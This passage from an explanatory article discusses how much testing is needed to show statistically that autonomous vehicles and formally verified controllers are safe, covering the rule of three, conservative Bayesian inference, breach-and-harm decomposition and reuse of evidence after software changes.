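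"95 per cent confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no harm in n hours would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean that the van has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. If harm occurs once in the n hours, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and if it occurs twice, to about 6.3/n.

### Butler and Finelli's million years

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft software that NASA studied. A typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single test machine would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 machines running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

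Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the falling failure rate doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. In one experiment, a program's failure rate dropped from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

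Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the program runs once per second, each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the chance of two versions failing together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be as high as one in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

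Testing may not reveal this problem. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli concluded that, at this level of reliability, experiments can't even show whether formal verification works better than other ways of designing software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

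### How far cars would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would require enough driving to observe about 96 deaths, which is 8.8 billion miles.

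Kalra and Paddock thought the test fleets of the time could not drive 275 million miles before the cars went on sale. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since reported more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. But the 275-million-mile result applies to one unchanged system with no deaths, and Waymo has had years to update its software. Most of Waymo's miles were also driven after its service had opened to passengers.

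More common events give clearer results. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The result is strong evidence about the service as a whole, but it doesn't show whether any formal method contributed.

### Counting a proof as evidence

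The rule of three does not use anything the company knew before the trial. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating it as data arrive, but nobody can justify a precise starting probability for every rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a much weaker claim, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the van meets its design goal". It gives the least favourable result from all the sets of starting probabilities that fit this claim.

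For a record with no failures, Zhao, Salako and colleagues prove what the worst case looks like. It puts all of the 90 per cent exactly at the design goal, ε, and the other 10 per cent just above the limit p that the company wants to demonstrate. The data can't easily distinguish these two rates. If θ is the starting confidence, the confidence after n clean hours is

θ × e^(−ε × n) / (θ × e^(−ε × n) + (1 − θ) × e^(−p × n))

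Being 90 per cent sure means odds of 9 to 1, and being 95 per cent sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. It does so when (p − ε) × n reaches about 0.75. If the design goal is a hundred times stricter than the limit, the company needs about 0.75/p clean hours instead of 3/p. For a limit of one harmful event per million hours, that is about 755,000 hours instead of 3 million.

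Zhao, Salako and colleagues find the same saving in Kalra and Paddock's example, where 69 million miles replace 275 million. But with only 10 per cent starting confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The method also requires much more driving once failures occur. One claim that would take about 5 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's approach takes 79 billion by this method after 43 deaths. Failure-free driving cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, however many miles are driven.

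So the saving depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems with similar proofs that turned out to be free of safety faults. Conventional safety software may have enough history for this, but learned controllers have very little. Racing-car controllers with proofs still crashed in the real hallway, so 90 per cent confidence in a proof about a network is hard to justify. It is easier to justify for a simple monitor without learned parts.

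### Why the log should name the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad show that a vague log can make a system look better than it is. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring 95 per cent confidence takes about 10 billion more correct decisions if the log records only "one failure", but about 10 trillion if it records whether the mistake was a missed hazard or an unnecessary intervention.

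A log that records the type of each mistake requires more evidence than one that doesn't. A good monitor might almost never make the type of mistake observed, so seeing one suggests that the monitor is bad. The larger figure also assumes that the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of mistake. If the assessor can't, no number of correct decisions would restore confidence.

When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence.

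### Splitting the risk into breaches and harm

A proof can reduce the testing in another way. If the proof is right, the collisions it rules out can happen only after one of its assumptions has failed. The rate of these collisions is therefore

rate of breaches × chance that a breach leads to harm

The company can measure these two quantities separately. Ten vans driving eight hours a day reach 10,000 hours in 125 days. If no breach occurs in that time, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 3 breaches per 10,000 hours.

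Next, engineers deliberately create breaches at a test site. They might wet the road, delay the brake signal or delete a foam pedestrian from the sensor data. If 300 tests cause no collision, the chance of harm after a breach is at most 1 in 100. The GoMentum team needed 10 to 15 minutes per run, so at that rate 300 tests would take 50 to 75 hours, plus setup time.

Multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit of 3 harmful events per million hours. Each limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so we can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold. Establishing the same upper limit by testing for harm directly would take a million hours without a harmful event at 95 per cent confidence, or about 770,000 at 90 per cent. The same ten vans would need 34 years to drive a million hours.

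Less perfect results weaken the claim.

| Result | Limit on harm, per million hours |
| --- | --- |
| No breaches, no harm in 300 tests | 3 |
| Same results, with at least 95% confidence | 4.5 |
| No breaches, harm in one of the 300 tests | 4.7 |
| 20 breaches, no harm in 300 tests | 29 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for city streets. To bring its limit back down to 3, the company would need about 2,900 tests without harm.

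### What the calculation takes for granted

The proof, the verifier, the property and the program in the van all have to be right. Suppose a reviewer sees a 1 per cent chance that something in that list is wrong. If it is, the only limit on harm comes from the direct record of 10,000 clean hours, which allows 3 harmful events in 10,000 hours. One per cent of that is 3 per million hours, which could double the total. The company can run a second verifier and search the logs for any moment when the van broke the property without a recorded breach. A single confirmed case would show that the proof, the program or the log is wrong. Collisions that the property doesn't cover, such as being hit from behind, need a separate estimate.

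The log also has to record the breaches that occur. If it misses half of them at random, the upper limit on the breach rate doubles. A type of breach that it never detects is a much worse problem, because 10,000 hours without a recorded breach then provide no information about how often that type occurs. To test detection, someone outside the team can create breaches without warning and check whether the log records them. Recordings from independent sensors can reveal types that nobody thought to create.

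Staged breaches must be about as dangerous as real ones. The company uses a test site to measure the chance of harm given a breach, and breaches there usually happen one at a time. On the street, heavy rain can weaken the brakes and blind the cameras together. Butler and Finelli's warning about independence therefore applies, even though multiplying the two numbers doesn't itself assume independence, since one of them is already conditional on a breach. If real breaches are ten times as likely to cause harm as staged ones, the limit falls to 30 per million hours.

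The team should therefore stage breaches that match the duration, severity and traffic of those recorded in shadow mode, including several at once. It should also vary the tests, since 300 repetitions at one wet corner provide little evidence about the rest of the city.

Finally, conditions have to stay stable. Ten thousand hours in a dry summer don't establish an upper bound on the breach rate in winter. Long stretches of clean hours may also occur because conditions are easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for correlation between runs by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed. In Salako and Muhammad's version, with even a small doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean stretch could also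 come from an unreliable system in easy conditions. The company can check for these problems by reporting the results separately for each season, district and type of weather, and by looking for breaches that cluster in time.

### After retraining or a move

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Taken literally, this means that earlier tests would no longer count after each retraining. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) call it an open question whether every update, major or minor, requires retesting. They expect formal methods to make rechecking cheaper than repeating road tests.

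Conservative Bayesian methods can carry over some of the evidence from before a change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a new version, or a move to a new city, after 69 million clean miles. If the company is certain that the change makes nothing worse, it needs no new miles. If it is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because this calculation drops the assumption that the vehicle probably meets the design goal and assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

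*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a move from winter to summer with unchanged software. Adverse situations make up 14 per cent of driving in winter and 9 per cent in summer, which supports 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter data soon stops helping. A company moving from summer to winter couldn't use this argument.

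Splitting the risk into breaches and harm also helps when the network is retrained. Ice and joggers don't depend on the network's weights, so much of the breach record can still apply. The company would have to rerun any proof that covers the network and repeat the staged breaches. It should also run the new version in shadow mode for a while, because the new version may choose different routes or speeds and so meet different breaches.

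### Who could supply the data

Operators have the best records. Waymo publishes crash rates and updates them on the federal crash-reporting schedule. Regulators can supply data on how much the vehicles drive. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data showing 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. Nearly half of Waymo's miles there carried no passenger. A rate of passenger injuries per mile would therefore make riding look safer than it is, because it would include miles driven without passengers.

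Insurers can provide an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. However, Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo has also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

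These figures cover crashes, rides and miles. To evaluate a proof, outsiders would also need the number of breaches, unnecessary interventions and hours for each software version. A regulator could require this data when it grants a permit, and an insurer could ask for it before setting a premium.

It is hard to know how many disappointing trials go unpublished, because there is no register of trials that companies have started. A company may not publish because it fears that a list of breaches would help the other side in a lawsuit, and a researcher may find it hard to publish a trial in which the monitor made no difference. Both explanations are plausible but lack direct evidence.

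There are clearer signs that useful data are missing. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers, found little variety in datasets and models, and called for closer links between universities and industry. The public accounts of the Boeing and Collins flights don't give the number of encounters. If companies had to register each trial before it began, outsiders could at least see which trials had no reported result.
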